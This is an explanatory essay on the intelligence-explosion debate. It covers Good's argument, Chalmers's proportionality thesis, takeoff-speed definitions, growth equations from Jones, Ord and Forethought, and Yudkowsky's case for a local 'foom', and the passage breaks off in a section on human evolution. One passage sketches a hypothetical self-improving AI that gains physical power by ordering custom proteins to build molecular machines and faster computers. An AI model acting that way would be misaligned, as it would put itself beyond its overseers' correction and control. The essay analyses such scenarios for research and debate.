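# Is an Intelligence Explosion Plausible? The Case for a Sudden AI Takeoff and the Case Against

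## What an intelligence explosion is and what people dispute about it

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in the ability of artificial intelligence (AI) caused by each generation of AI systems helping to build a better one. Researchers disagree about how far and how fast this process would go. Some expect it to produce superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, within days or months. Others expect that to take decades, or expect the improvements to shrink with each generation until progress nearly stops. Researchers also disagree about whether one company or laboratory could reach superintelligence alone, and whether anyone can predict what the world would be like afterward.

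### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, put the idea forward in 1965 in a paper called "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". The argument fills a single paragraph. As premises and conclusion, it goes like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being.
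2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. So there would be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

If such a machine exists, the first three lines are hard to dispute. The weak step is the move to the fourth, where Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known believers in a sudden explosion, wrote in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), "Many have since gone on to question Good's unquestionable."

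In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers spelled out what Good left implicit. Suppose humans build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines. It can then design a machine better than any that humans can design, and so better than itself, since humans designed it. The same reasoning applies to each successor. This gives a series of ever more intelligent machines, but leaves open how much each one improves on the last. To get an explosion, Chalmers needs a further assumption, the "proportionality thesis", which says that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

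The thesis could fail because of diminishing returns, where each further unit of effort or ability brings a smaller gain than the last. Chalmers imagines a 10 percent increase in intelligence that yields only a 5 percent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Every machine would be smarter than its maker, but none would ever be more than about 21 percent above the starting point. Good's fourth line would then be false even though his third was true of every generation. Chalmers notes that the thesis could also fail if there is a ceiling on intelligence, or if more intelligent systems are not much better designers.

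Good also says nothing about time in his paragraph. Chalmers adds the assumption that machines beyond the human level will run on hardware much faster than brains, so later steps will take less time than the first. Even then, the conclusion holds only "absent defeaters", such as a nuclear war, a human decision to stop, or a lack of interest among the machines.

Chalmers thinks the argument works without a single quantity called intelligence, which many psychologists doubt exists. In his view, it needs only some capacity, such as programming ability, that can be used to improve itself and that correlates with other capacities people care about, such as the ability to do science. How strongly they correlate is an empirical question, and a runaway improvement in programming might not bring a similar improvement in wisdom.

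### How AI can improve AI

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers that a computer adjusts little by little, in a process called training, until the model does well at its tasks. People choose the algorithm, prepare the data and practice problems, and run many experiments to find which changes help. An AI system can take over some of this work without being anything like Good's ultraintelligent machine.

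An AI system can look for better algorithms, such as one that reaches the same ability with half the computation. It can also improve training by writing practice problems and grading the attempts, and help design faster chips. If a program can do the work of one researcher, its owners can run a thousand copies, provided they have enough chips. Chalmers credits the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff with noticing this last possibility, a population explosion of artificial researchers, in 1985.

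All of this counts as recursive self-improvement, the general name for any process in which AI does some or all of the work of making better AI. The "self" is a little misleading, because no machine has to rewrite its own program and humans may still do most of the work. Recursive self-improvement also doesn't have to lead to an intelligence explosion. A company whose engineers get modest help from AI in building the next model already has a form of it, though perhaps a very weak one.

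The routes also differ in generation time, which is how long one trip round the loop takes. A team can test a change to an algorithm on machines it already owns, but a factory has to make a new chip before anyone can test it. Yudkowsky's scenario of a sudden explosion depends on this difference, because the AI finds large improvements it can use immediately, before anyone builds new chip factories. In a software intelligence explosion, better algorithms alone drive accelerating progress while the amount of hardware stays fixed.

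Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that if AI could fully stand in for human researchers, it would produce a century of technological progress in a decade. That tenfold speed-up would drastically change most people's lives, but people also use "intelligence explosion" for something much faster, such as a machine that overtakes the world in a week.

### What people mean by "singularity"

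The word "singularity" has made the confusion worse. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) found nine meanings in the literature, including both accelerating progress and the moment when progress stops accelerating. In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky sorted the serious uses into three schools of thought.

The school of accelerating change, whose best-known member is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that technology helps people make more technology, so change keeps getting faster. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential, which forecasters can use to predict when AI will arrive. The event horizon school, which goes back to the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, holds that minds smarter than ours will make the future different in kind from the past. Its strong claim is that nobody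 can predict this future at all. Yudkowsky puts himself with Good in the intelligence explosion school, which holds that intelligence is the source of technology, so technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, until the process reaches physical limits.

The mild versions support one another, but the strong ones conflict. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who extends Moore's law, the historical doubling of hardware capacity about every two years, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI and draws conclusions about 2099. The strong event horizon claim implies that no such prediction is possible, while the strong explosion claim implies that progress would be much faster than predicted, since the minds doing the research would no longer be working at the speed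 of human neurons.

Sandberg credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with making much the same division in 1998. Bostrom distinguished verticality (technological progress becomes extremely fast), superintelligence (someone creates minds well beyond the human level) and unpredictability (nobody can know what comes afterwards). He complained that Vinge seemed to believe all three without making clear which belonged to the definition. It was therefore unclear whether a singularity would have happened if the first two came true and the third did not. Vinge replied that the idea came down to two claims, that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress and that progress after that would be harder to understand than past progress. Verticality was only "a plausible side effect", and nothing had to become infinite. Vinge, who popularised the word "singularity",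 thus did not make speed part of its definition, while Chalmers uses the word for Good's feedback loop.

### Four questions

It is easier to drop the word and ask separately whether the loop accelerates, how fast it goes, whether it stays inside one project, and whether anyone can foresee what follows.

Yudkowsky illustrates acceleration with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depended on the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. If that number is below one, the reaction dies away. In Fermi's pile it was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes (its doubling time) until the team shut the pile down after 28 minutes. An average barely above one was therefore enough to multiply the neutron level by about 16,000 in 14 doublings.

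Yudkowsky's uranium comparison is only an analogy, but it helps sort opinions about what happens when AI uses its abilities to build better AI. In an "intelligence fizzle", each gain requires exponentially more computing power than the one before, and millions of artificial geniuses get only slightly more done than one. In an "intelligence combustion", AI gradually takes over more of the world's mental work, and economic growth shifts to a higher rate. In an "intelligence explosion", the first system to keep gaining from improving itself very quickly pulls ahead of the others.

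Even steady doubling may be too slow for the explosion most believers have in mind. Thorstad (2024) calculates in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that an intelligence that doubled every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. Most writers on the explosion therefore assume that the doubling time keeps shrinking, which is the stronger sense in which a loop can accelerate.

The loop can accelerate and still be slow. If its doublings take ten years, then nine, then eight, there is plenty of time for a political response. The passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it is usually called "takeoff". A takeoff is hard or fast if it takes days to months, and soft or slow if it takes years or decades. Writers put the boundaries in different places, and Bostrom, according to Thorstad, counts a takeoff as fast only if it is over within minutes, hours or days. In *Singularity*,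 the economist Robin Hanson (1998) identified speed as the main point of dispute with Vinge. Most people will grant that minds could transform themselves beyond recognition over a billion years, but Vinge thought a few years would probably be enough.

Fast progress is also different from discontinuous progress, which is far above what the earlier trend predicted. If an ability has doubled every six months for a decade and does so again, the change is fast but in line with the trend. A jump in a single month equal to ten years of progress at the old rate would be discontinuous.

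A takeoff is local if it happens within one project or system rather than across an industry or the world economy. In the strong version of the explosion, nicknamed "foom", one project goes quickly from modest to overwhelming ability, mostly by its own efforts. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated foom in an exchange later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

These answers do not always go together. Hanson rejects foom but expects the economy to grow far faster than it does today. One of his models concerns emulations, or "ems", which are digital minds that engineers make by scanning particular human brains and simulating them in software. Once computers can run ems, capital can be turned freely into skilled labour. By Yudkowsky's account, Hanson concludes that the world economy would then double in a matter of months, compared with about twenty years at annual growth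 of 3 or 4 percent. The model does not need minds smarter than humans, and Yudkowsky regards their absence as its great omission. Chalmers, for a different purpose, makes the related point that copying a brain more accurately does not by itself produce a more intelligent one.

According to AISafety.info, an introductory reference site, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considers an intelligence explosion "very likely" but also predicts a slow takeoff, one that starts gradually and becomes extremely fast later. He therefore does not expect a calm few decades. Yudkowsky has come to think that even a hard takeoff does not strictly need recursive self-improvement, because ordinary improvement by human engineers might produce big enough leaps first.

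Vinge is most influential on the question of foresight, which is whether we can predict what the world would be like afterward. Answering the other three questions does not settle this one. Even a slow transition could lead to an incomprehensible world, while competition, scarcity and trade could work much as they do now after a fast one.

### "Not soon" and "unlikely at any time"

Critics of the intelligence explosion hold quite different views, though people often lump them together. Some say human-level AI is a long way off, while others say an explosion is unlikely even after human-level AI arrives.

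Chalmers defended the argument for an intelligence explosion without expecting human-level AI soon. In 2010 he wrote that he would be surprised to see it within three decades, though he put the chance of it arriving before 2100 at somewhat over one half. In his version of the argument, "before long" meant within centuries and "soon after" meant within decades. Thorstad, by contrast, is prepared to grant for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he objects to the assumption that their intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate through many orders of magnitude. He thinks this is an extraordinary claim for which nobody has produced sufficiently strong evidence, though he does not call it physically impossible.

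Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and in 1996 Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021, an estimate he later withdrew. These failed forecasts are a reason to distrust the next confident date, but they are almost no evidence about whether AI self-improvement would accelerate once it began. Similarly, rapid progress in AI counts heavily against anyone who said "not soon", but Thorstad could accept all of it and still ask what happens to the returns as the easy improvements run out. Hanson's case against "foom" also doesn't depend on the date, but it is narrower, because he disputes only that a single project would leave everybody else behind.

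## How a self-improvement loop grows, in equations

Whether a self-improvement loop speeds up depends on how much faster research goes when the AI doing it gets better. Let A stand for the ability of the best AI system, or for its efficiency, meaning how much useful work it does with a given amount of computing. The simplest equation for the loop is:

dA/dt = k × A^p

The left side, dA/dt, is how fast A is rising. The constant k scales that speed, and the growth exponent p determines how strongly the speed depends on the current level of A.

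### Slower, steady and faster doublings

When p equals 1, doubling A doubles the speed of improvement, so every doubling takes the same time. A therefore grows exponentially, like money at compound interest.

When p is below 1, doubling A less than doubles the speed, so each doubling takes longer than the one before. At p = 1/2, A grows with the square of time, and at p = 0 it rises by the same amount every year. The equation has no ceiling, so AI would still keep improving forever.

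When p is above 1, each doubling of A is shorter than the last by a constant factor. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite time, just as the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never passes 2. A therefore becomes infinite on a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity.

An exponent barely above 1 is enough to produce a singularity, though it may take a long time to arrive. The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, solved the equation for a loop that starts with A and k both at 1. The singularity comes after 1/(p − 1) units of time, where one unit is the time A would need to double if it kept growing at its starting speed. That is one unit for p = 2, ten for p = 1.1 and a hundred for p = 1.01. If the unit were a year, growth with p = 1.01 would look exponential for decades.

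The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects A to become infinite. He thinks they expect the equation to stop fitting before then. Sandberg compares this with theories of gravity, where infinities show where a theory stops applying but are no reason to reject it elsewhere. He found that economists tended to choose equations that rule out explosive growth, because infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible. But an equation that eventually fails can still be accurate for the next ten doublings.

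In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten said he knew of no theoretical reason to expect a literal singularity. He argued that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano replied in the comments that human output had done so over the long run. He granted that growth rates cannot rise for ever, but thought most people would count a rise to 100 percent a year as a singularity anyway. That seems right, since output can still grow a thousandfold before levelling off.

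### Where the exponent comes from

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for how researchers produce new ideas:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ (delta) is how productive each one is. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1. When it is below 1, twice as many researchers working at the same time get less than twice as much done, because they duplicate work and have to coordinate. The term β (beta) represents "fishing-out", which means that people find the easy ideas first, so each further improvement takes more effort.

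If the number of researchers stays fixed and β is above zero, the exponent on A is below 1, so A grows slower than exponentially. Jones attributed the steady exponential rise of technology to population growth, which supplied more and more researchers.

AI research could supply its own researchers. If A is the efficiency of AI software and C is the amount of computing power available, the amount of AI labour is their product, L = C × A. A laboratory that doubles the efficiency of its software can run twice as many artificial researchers on the same chips. With C × A in place of L, Jones's equation becomes:

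dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

In a software intelligence explosion C is constant, so this reduces to the simple equation with p = 1 + λ − β. The extra labour adds λ to the exponent and fishing-out subtracts β. Growth is faster than exponential when λ is larger than β, that is, when λ/β is above 1.

That ratio is r, the returns to software research. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, explains it through a question: when cumulative research inputs double, how many times does software double? If λ is 1, Jones's equation makes A^β proportional to all the research done so far, so one doubling of total effort brings 1/β doublings of A. With r = 2, doubling the total effort makes the software four times as efficient. With r = 0.5 it makes the software only about 41 percent more efficient. (Ord uses the letter r for the exponent p, which makes the papers easy to misread side by side.)

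### Ten doublings at four values of r

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives a rule for how the doubling time changes. After A doubles, improvement runs 2^p times as fast, but the next doubling requires twice the increase in A, so it takes 2^(1 − p) times as long as the last one. If λ = 1, that factor equals 2^(1/r − 1).

Suppose the first doubling takes three months, the recent pace of software progress that Forethought assumes. Ten doublings make the software 1,024 times as efficient.

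| r | p | Each doubling time, as a multiple of the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Ten doublings in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.71 | 4 days | about 10 months |
| 1.2 | 1.17 | 0.89 | 1 month | about 19 months |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 months | 30 months |
| 0.7 | 0.57 | 1.35 | 3.6 years | about 13 years |

At r = 2 the singularity comes about ten days after the tenth doubling. At r = 1.2 it comes about 27 months from the start, before the loop with r = 1 has finished its ten doublings. The early stages look much alike, though. The four loops take roughly 7, 8, 9 and 12 months to complete three doublings, an eightfold gain, and an observer with noisy data could easily confuse r = 1.2 with r = 1. Forethought's estimates of r run from 0.4 to 3.6, which leaves open whether AI research is above or below the threshold of r = 1.

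The value of r determines whether the loop speeds up or slows down, and λ determines how sharply. If λ is 0.5 and r is still 2, the ten doublings take about 15 months, because extra artificial researchers get in one another's way. If λ is 0.5 and r is 0.7, they take a little over five years instead of thirteen, because a lower λ also makes the slowdown more gradual.

The four-day doubling in the top row is somewhat suspect. Within four days, AI systems would have to find a set of improvements, test them, build them into a new system and put it to work. The equation has no term for how long these steps take.

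### Solomonoff's and Moravec's early models

Ray Solomonoff, whom Chalmers credited with the idea of a population explosion of artificial researchers, also wrote equations for it. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), he assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years when the computer science community is entirely human. If artificial researchers double the size of that community, the halving time falls to two years. As computing gets cheaper, the same money buys more artificial researchers, who cut the cost faster still.

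In these equations, the date of the singularity depends on how much people spend, but a hundredfold cut in spending makes the wait less than five times as long. If one year's spending, at the starting price, would buy as much capacity as the whole human community has, the singularity arrives in about four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending it takes 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21 and a half.

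In Ord's simpler version, AI supplies all the labour behind Moore's law, and the first doubling of computer speed takes two years. The AI researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … adds up to four years, at which point speed is infinite.

Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity, because infinities in science usually mean that the equations are breaking down. He estimated instead that the scientific community would grow a hundredfold in about 11 years. He questioned whether computing costs would keep falling, which had so far required radically new technologies such as the transistor and the integrated circuit. Ord adds that chipmakers have needed ever more researchers and money to keep Moore's law going, and that they cannot produce a new generation of chips in an arbitrarily short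 time.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) examined how strong the feedback between knowledge and computer speed must be to produce a singularity. In his first version, every new piece of knowledge multiplies computer speed. Speed then grows exponentially if humans add knowledge at a steady rate, and a singularity follows if computers do the research themselves. Moravec thought the multiplication "surely too optimistic", because many discoveries make earlier ones obsolete, so he tried weaker links between knowledge and speed. If speed is only proportional to knowledge, progress is exponential. Contrary to his expectation, the singularity returns if speed rises with the square of knowledge, which happens when both the number of computers and the power of each one grow in proportion to knowledge.

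### Faster than exponential without a singularity

In the simple equation with its fixed exponent, all growth that is faster than exponential leads to a singularity. Ord shows that this is an accident of the formula. To see why, let the speed of improvement depend on A in any way at all, so that dA/dt = f(A). The time A needs to cross a small stretch is the length of the stretch divided by the speed there. Adding up these times over every level from the starting point to infinity gives the total travel time:

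t* = ∫ dA / f(A)

If that total is finite and f(A) is always positive, A reaches a singularity at t*. If the total is infinite, A stays finite at all times, however steeply it rises.

When dA/dt is proportional to a power of A above 1, the doubling times add up to a finite total. If instead dA/dt = A × log A, the growth rate is log A, which rises by the same amount each time A doubles, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. If A starts at 10, then over equal stretches of time it goes to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million, squaring each time. Its doubling times shrink towards zero roughly in the pattern 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4. The sum of those fractions grows without limit, so A doubles only finitely many times before any given date.

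Ord gives a reason why a real loop might behave this way. If A is the number of artificial researchers, each might become slightly more productive as the others supply more findings to build on, with the benefit growing as the logarithm of A. Kurzweil had suggested the same form in a 2003 exchange with Moravec and Vinge, partly because he could not see how infinite knowledge could come from a finite world. Moravec found that squaring the logarithm restores the singularity.

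In continuous equations this is little more than a curiosity, because the formula has to fall in a very narrow gap between A and any higher power of A, and a small amount of fishing-out would push it back below the gap. Ord accepts this, but the gap gets much wider once the equations include the time each loop takes.

### Why the generation time matters

A differential equation treats improvement as continuous, as though each small gain fed back into research immediately. Real gains come in steps, because a better training method helps with the next round of research only after someone has used it to train a model. Ord compares this to feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the howl grows in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to travel from the loudspeaker to the microphone. Steps that short hardly matter to a listener, but a step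 in AI research may last months or years.

Suppose that each generation of AI takes one year and adds A² to its ability, A. If A starts at 1, it grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after five years. In the continuous version, dA/dt = A², A reaches infinity after one year. In the stepwise version it never does, because only finitely many steps fit into a finite time and each adds a finite amount. This is true however large the steps are, as long as each is finite, even if they grow much faster than A².

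A singularity therefore requires that the steps get shorter. Ord states the exact requirement as a theorem. Call the length of the nth generation T(n) and the gain it brings ΔA(n). Then A has a singularity if and only if:

- the generation times add up to a finite total (the "Zeno condition", after the Greek philosopher's paradox about infinitely many steps in a finite time); and
- the gains add up to infinity (the "boundlessness condition").

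To prove this, first suppose the generation times add up to infinity. Then only finitely many generations happen before any given date, so A is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite total, A stays below a fixed level even after infinitely many generations. If the generation times have a finite total but the gains do not, all the generations happen by a finite date and together they raise A past every level.

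Chalmers's fizzling machines, which improve by 10 percent, then 5, then 2.5, fail the boundlessness condition no matter how fast they improve. Gains of the same size each time satisfy it easily, and even gains that shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 are large enough. The Zeno condition is hard to satisfy. Halving the generation time each round is enough, but generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 are not. Ord concludes that a singularity depends mostly on shorter generations and very little on bigger gains. In this setting, one should normally expect growth that is faster than exponential but never singular. He gets the same result from continuous equations with a time delay, so it does not depend on dividing progress into separate generations.

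The theorem is about infinity, though, so it can be a poor guide to which loops would be alarming. In one of Ord's examples, the generation times are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and each generation multiplies A by 2^A. That loop has no singularity, but if A starts at 1, it has more than 600 digits after four generations, which take about two units of time. In another example, the generation times shrink very slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, and the gains in A are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. This loop reaches a singularity, but only after about a hundred units of time, and after two units A has risen by only about 2. The loop without a singularity would therefore hit the limits of physics when the other had barely grown. Ord says only that he hopes divisions drawn at infinity will also be natural ones in the finite world.

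### A floor under the generation time

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. An AI agent can rewrite its own scaffold, the program that feeds it instructions and connects it to tools, within seconds. But if the model stays the same, rewriting the scaffold would probably bring a few gains and then no more. Improving the method for the main phase of training takes months. A successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades to design.

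AI could shorten many of these delays, for example by making training faster, but each delay would still have some minimum length. Once generations cannot get any shorter, growth becomes exponential if each one improves A by the same percentage, or linear if each adds the same fixed amount. Growth would stay faster than exponential only if the gains grew faster than A itself, and even then there would be no singularity.

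A floor on generation time removes the singularity but can still leave growth extremely fast. In the Solomonoff series, successive doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and the next would take about three weeks. If no generation can be shorter than one month, speed instead doubles every month from then on, which is about a 4,000-fold increase every year.

For this reason Ord suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report their generation times. Growth figures alone would not settle whether a singularity was coming. If growth rose from 10 percent a month to 20 percent and then 30 percent, and kept gaining ten percentage points each month, there would never be a singularity, though a reader of the economic models might infer one from the first three figures. Any finite stretch of data fits both curves that reach a singularity and curves that don't, because growth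 can always slow down or speed up later. Ord would still count rising returns as some evidence for an explosion and falling returns as some evidence against it.

### Ceilings, and the shape of the whole curve

A ceiling limits how high A can rise, whereas a floor limits how fast. Ord describes several possible ceilings at very different heights. The highest is a limit on intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn new facts, could lose a game that began from a bad enough position, and could not calculate the distant future of a chaotic system. Resources may run out well before A reaches that limit, since the solar system has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars and spreading to the others would be slow.

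Other ceilings depend on the technology used. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may be much less capable than the best algorithm that uses the same amount of computing. Training data may lack much of what an AI would need to learn, especially knowledge that people never put into words. Self-improvement may also stall early because of some weakness in the AI that began it. So two intelligence explosions could end at different levels, and both could stop well short of omniscience.

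Knowledge could also have a limit. Sandberg describes a model in which the universe contains a finite number of useful facts, which become harder to find as fewer remain. Knowledge then follows a logistic, or S-shaped, curve. It grows almost exponentially at first, reaches its fastest growth when half the facts have been found, and then slows.

Forethought guesses that software could become between a million and ten thousand trillion times as efficient after AI takes over all AI research, or 20 to 53 doublings. It bases this range partly on how efficiently humans learn and partly on guesses about how far AI could surpass that. In its model, r falls by an equal step with each doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling. Progress stops accelerating earlier, when r drops below 1. A loop that starts at r = 2 accelerates for the first half of the doublings to the ceiling, while one that starts at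 1.2 does so for only the first sixth.

In the worked example, if the ceiling is 20 doublings away, the loop that starts at r = 2 completes its first ten doublings in about 11 months, hardly longer than before. The loop that starts at r = 1.2 needs about 29 months, almost the same as with plain exponential growth. A distant ceiling can therefore cancel nearly all the acceleration in a weak loop long before the loop reaches it. Forethought admits that its rule for how r declines is quite specific and could be wrong in either direction.

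Ord expects the floor to take effect before the ceiling. On his account, A first grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI does more of the work, generations get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the generation time reaches its floor, growth is exponential again, but much steeper than at first. Finally, A nears its ceiling and the curve levels off. The faster-than-exponential stage might cover a huge range of ability, which would make explosive equations useful for that stage even though they fail before and after it.

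He offers this as one plausible course and assumes a constant percentage gain per generation. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), recorded in July, Ord said that recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion. However, his paper doesn't rule out rapid progress. If AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, a decade of progress would take one year.

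### The choice of measure

All of this assumes that A is measured on a sensible scale, and chess shows how much the choice of scale matters. Chess players' strength is usually expressed as an Elo rating. A player rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to score 64 percent in their games. Felten observed in a Princeton CITP post that the best programs' ratings had risen along a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and the efficiency of the algorithms had grown exponentially. He took this as evidence that exponential inputs can yield only linear gains in intelligence.

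Readers objected that the straight line came from the scale, since an Elo rating is a logarithm. Felten agreed, in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), that the exponential of the rating would predict exactly the same results. On that scale, the programs' historical gain of about 50 points a year means that their odds against a fixed opponent doubled about every two and a half years. In the simple growth equation, the same games would give p = 0 on the Elo scale and p = 1 on the exponential scale.

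Felten defended Elo as the natural measure because chess officials had chosen it long before anyone argued about AI, and the US Chess Federation spaces its skill classes evenly along it. Both reasons show that Elo is convenient for sorting human players, but each 100 points may still not be an equal step in intelligence. Ord argues that the odds are the more fundamental quantity.

Chess has a ceiling on either scale. A program that plays half its games without error would score at least half the points in those games against a perfect opponent, and so at least 25 percent overall. That puts it within about 200 rating points of perfect play. Felten cited research that placed perfect play at around 3,600, when the best programs were rated about 3,400 to 3,500. Chess programs can therefore stop improving because of a limit in chess, however much room remains for intelligence in general to improve.

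Whether growth reaches a singularity depends less on the choice of scale than whether growth is exponential. If A goes to infinity by a certain date, so do its logarithm and its square root. Two measures give the same answer about a singularity if each grows without limit whenever the other does. Some pairs don't meet this condition, such as an AI system's success rate and its average number of tasks per failure. As the success rate rises from 90 percent to 99 percent to 99.9 percent, the average number of tasks per failure rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000. If the system becomes perfectly reliable, that average is infinite, while the success rate is 100 percent.

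Ord borrows from physics a distinction between infinities that come from how we describe something and infinities in the thing itself. The first mathematical description of a black hole had an infinity at the black hole's outer boundary, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from their choice of coordinates and would vanish in others. An infinite time between failures is harmless in the same way, and it could really happen, because only a ratio would become infinite.

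He applies this to one of the best-known measures of AI progress, the time horizon published by the evaluation organisation METR. It measures how long a skilled human would take to do the computer tasks that an AI system can complete. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of tasks METR tests, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to learn continually from experience. Another system might solve much harder problems with far less computing. The time horizon is also a length of time rather than a speed, so a rising horizon does not by itself mean that generations are getting shorter.

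The same caution applies to A in the equation derived from Jones's. A is efficiency there, and doubling it doubles the number of artificial researchers that can run on the available chips but doesn't make each one any better. Ord therefore calls the result an efficiency explosion, or more exactly a labour explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound on what could happen, because the artificial researchers could also work on becoming more intelligent, and would presumably choose whichever mix of the two was most effective.

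People can measure efficiency, but they do not agree on what intelligence is. Some define it as performance across many tasks. The AI researcher François Chollet defines it as how efficiently a system learns new skills, so two systems with the same test scores could differ greatly in intelligence. Nobody has yet shown how to convert doublings of efficiency into amounts of intelligence under either definition. Much recent progress has come from training models on problems whose answers a computer can check. Ord notes that performance may level off where no such check exists, even for a system with unlimited computing power.

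## The case for a sudden takeoff by a single project

We can use equations to work out what follows from a given exponent, but not to find the exponent for real AI research. In his case for foom, Yudkowsky argues, mostly without numbers, that a self-improving AI would get large returns quickly and keep them inside one project. He made this case in blog posts during his 2008 debate with Hanson, who expected a more gradual and widely shared change. He later reworked it in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

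In Yudkowsky's scenario, a company, university, hedge fund or government develops its AI until improvements keep leading to further improvements. The AI then improves itself for anywhere from seconds to years, until it can solve a scientific problem that gives it power over the physical world, such as predicting how proteins fold. Yudkowsky thought this would let the AI order custom proteins from laboratories, use them to build molecular machines, and then make much faster computers. After that, events would depend mostly on the AI's goals.

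The scenario has four requirements:

- The AI can get major gains by doing better computer science than the people who built it.
- It can get them from computing power that it already has or can quickly rent, without waiting for new chip factories.
- It can keep reinvesting the gains until it is far better than humans at solving problems.
- It can turn that advantage into practical power, starting from the technology humans already have.

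### Thinking that improves the thinker

Yudkowsky's argument centers on the return on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra thinking ability a mind gains by using that ability to improve itself. He argues that so far, the thing doing the improving has stayed roughly fixed. Natural selection improved brains, but better brains did not improve how natural selection works. Humans used their brains to build science and technology, but could not use the results to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI that does AI research could make equivalent improvements to itself.

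In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky compares recursive self-improvement to reinvesting the interest from bonds. A bondholder who spends the interest receives the same amount every year, but one who buys more bonds with it gets compound growth. Human researchers have produced exponential progress in computing with brains that did not change. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if progress stayed exponential once the improving computers did the research.

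The gains from a closed loop can still level off, and Yudkowsky gives examples in *Recursion, Magic* (2008). One is an optimizing compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code and makes them run faster. Suppose someone runs it on itself and it becomes 20 percent faster. With the time saved, it can find 20 percent more speed-ups, so the next version is 24 percent faster than the original and the one after that is 24.8 percent faster, but the total gain never passes 25 percent.

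A more ambitious case is EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980. It solved problems with rules of thumb and could apply those rules to one another. For instance, it began with the rule "investigate extreme cases" and moved on to investigating cases close to the extremes. EURISKO became champion at the war game Traveller without ever having played a human. But it eventually stopped improving itself, even though Lenat stepped in to remove bad rules.

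Yudkowsky gives a similar explanation for why Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, did not take over the world. Engelbart's team built computer tools partly to build better tools. Yudkowsky guesses that such tools made people about 10 percent better at some of the work, but the tools could not invent better tools on their own. The result might have been different if each click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

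Yudkowsky therefore predicts that a self-improving AI will either stall or break through into very fast growth. He thinks steady, moderate progress would need a law of diminishing returns with almost exactly the right shape, which he calls a "keyhole". A commenter on *Hard Takeoff* objected that the growth constant in a compound-interest equation can take any value, so there is no line between fast and slow. The objection seems right, since the ten doublings in the earlier worked example took anything from 10 months to 13 years, depending on r, and every length in between is possible. A closed loop makes the outcome sensitive to the returns, but Yudkowsky still needs a reason to think that the returns are high.

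### The evidence from human evolution

His main reason is the history of the human brain. Natural selection is a very poor way to design things, because it keeps random changes that help immediately and involves no planning. Yet in about five million years it turned an animal something like a chimpanzee into one that could land on the Moon, while the brain grew only about fourfold.

Yudkowsky first argues that gains in intelligence did not become drastically harder as our ancestors evolved. If each gain had been ten times as hard as the last, progress should have slowed dramatically. It took roughly 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million more to get to modern humans. Yudkowsky admits that nobody can say exactly how much cognitive progress each interval contains, but he thinks brain sizes, tools, campfires and throat anatomy all suggest steady or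 slightly accelerating progress.

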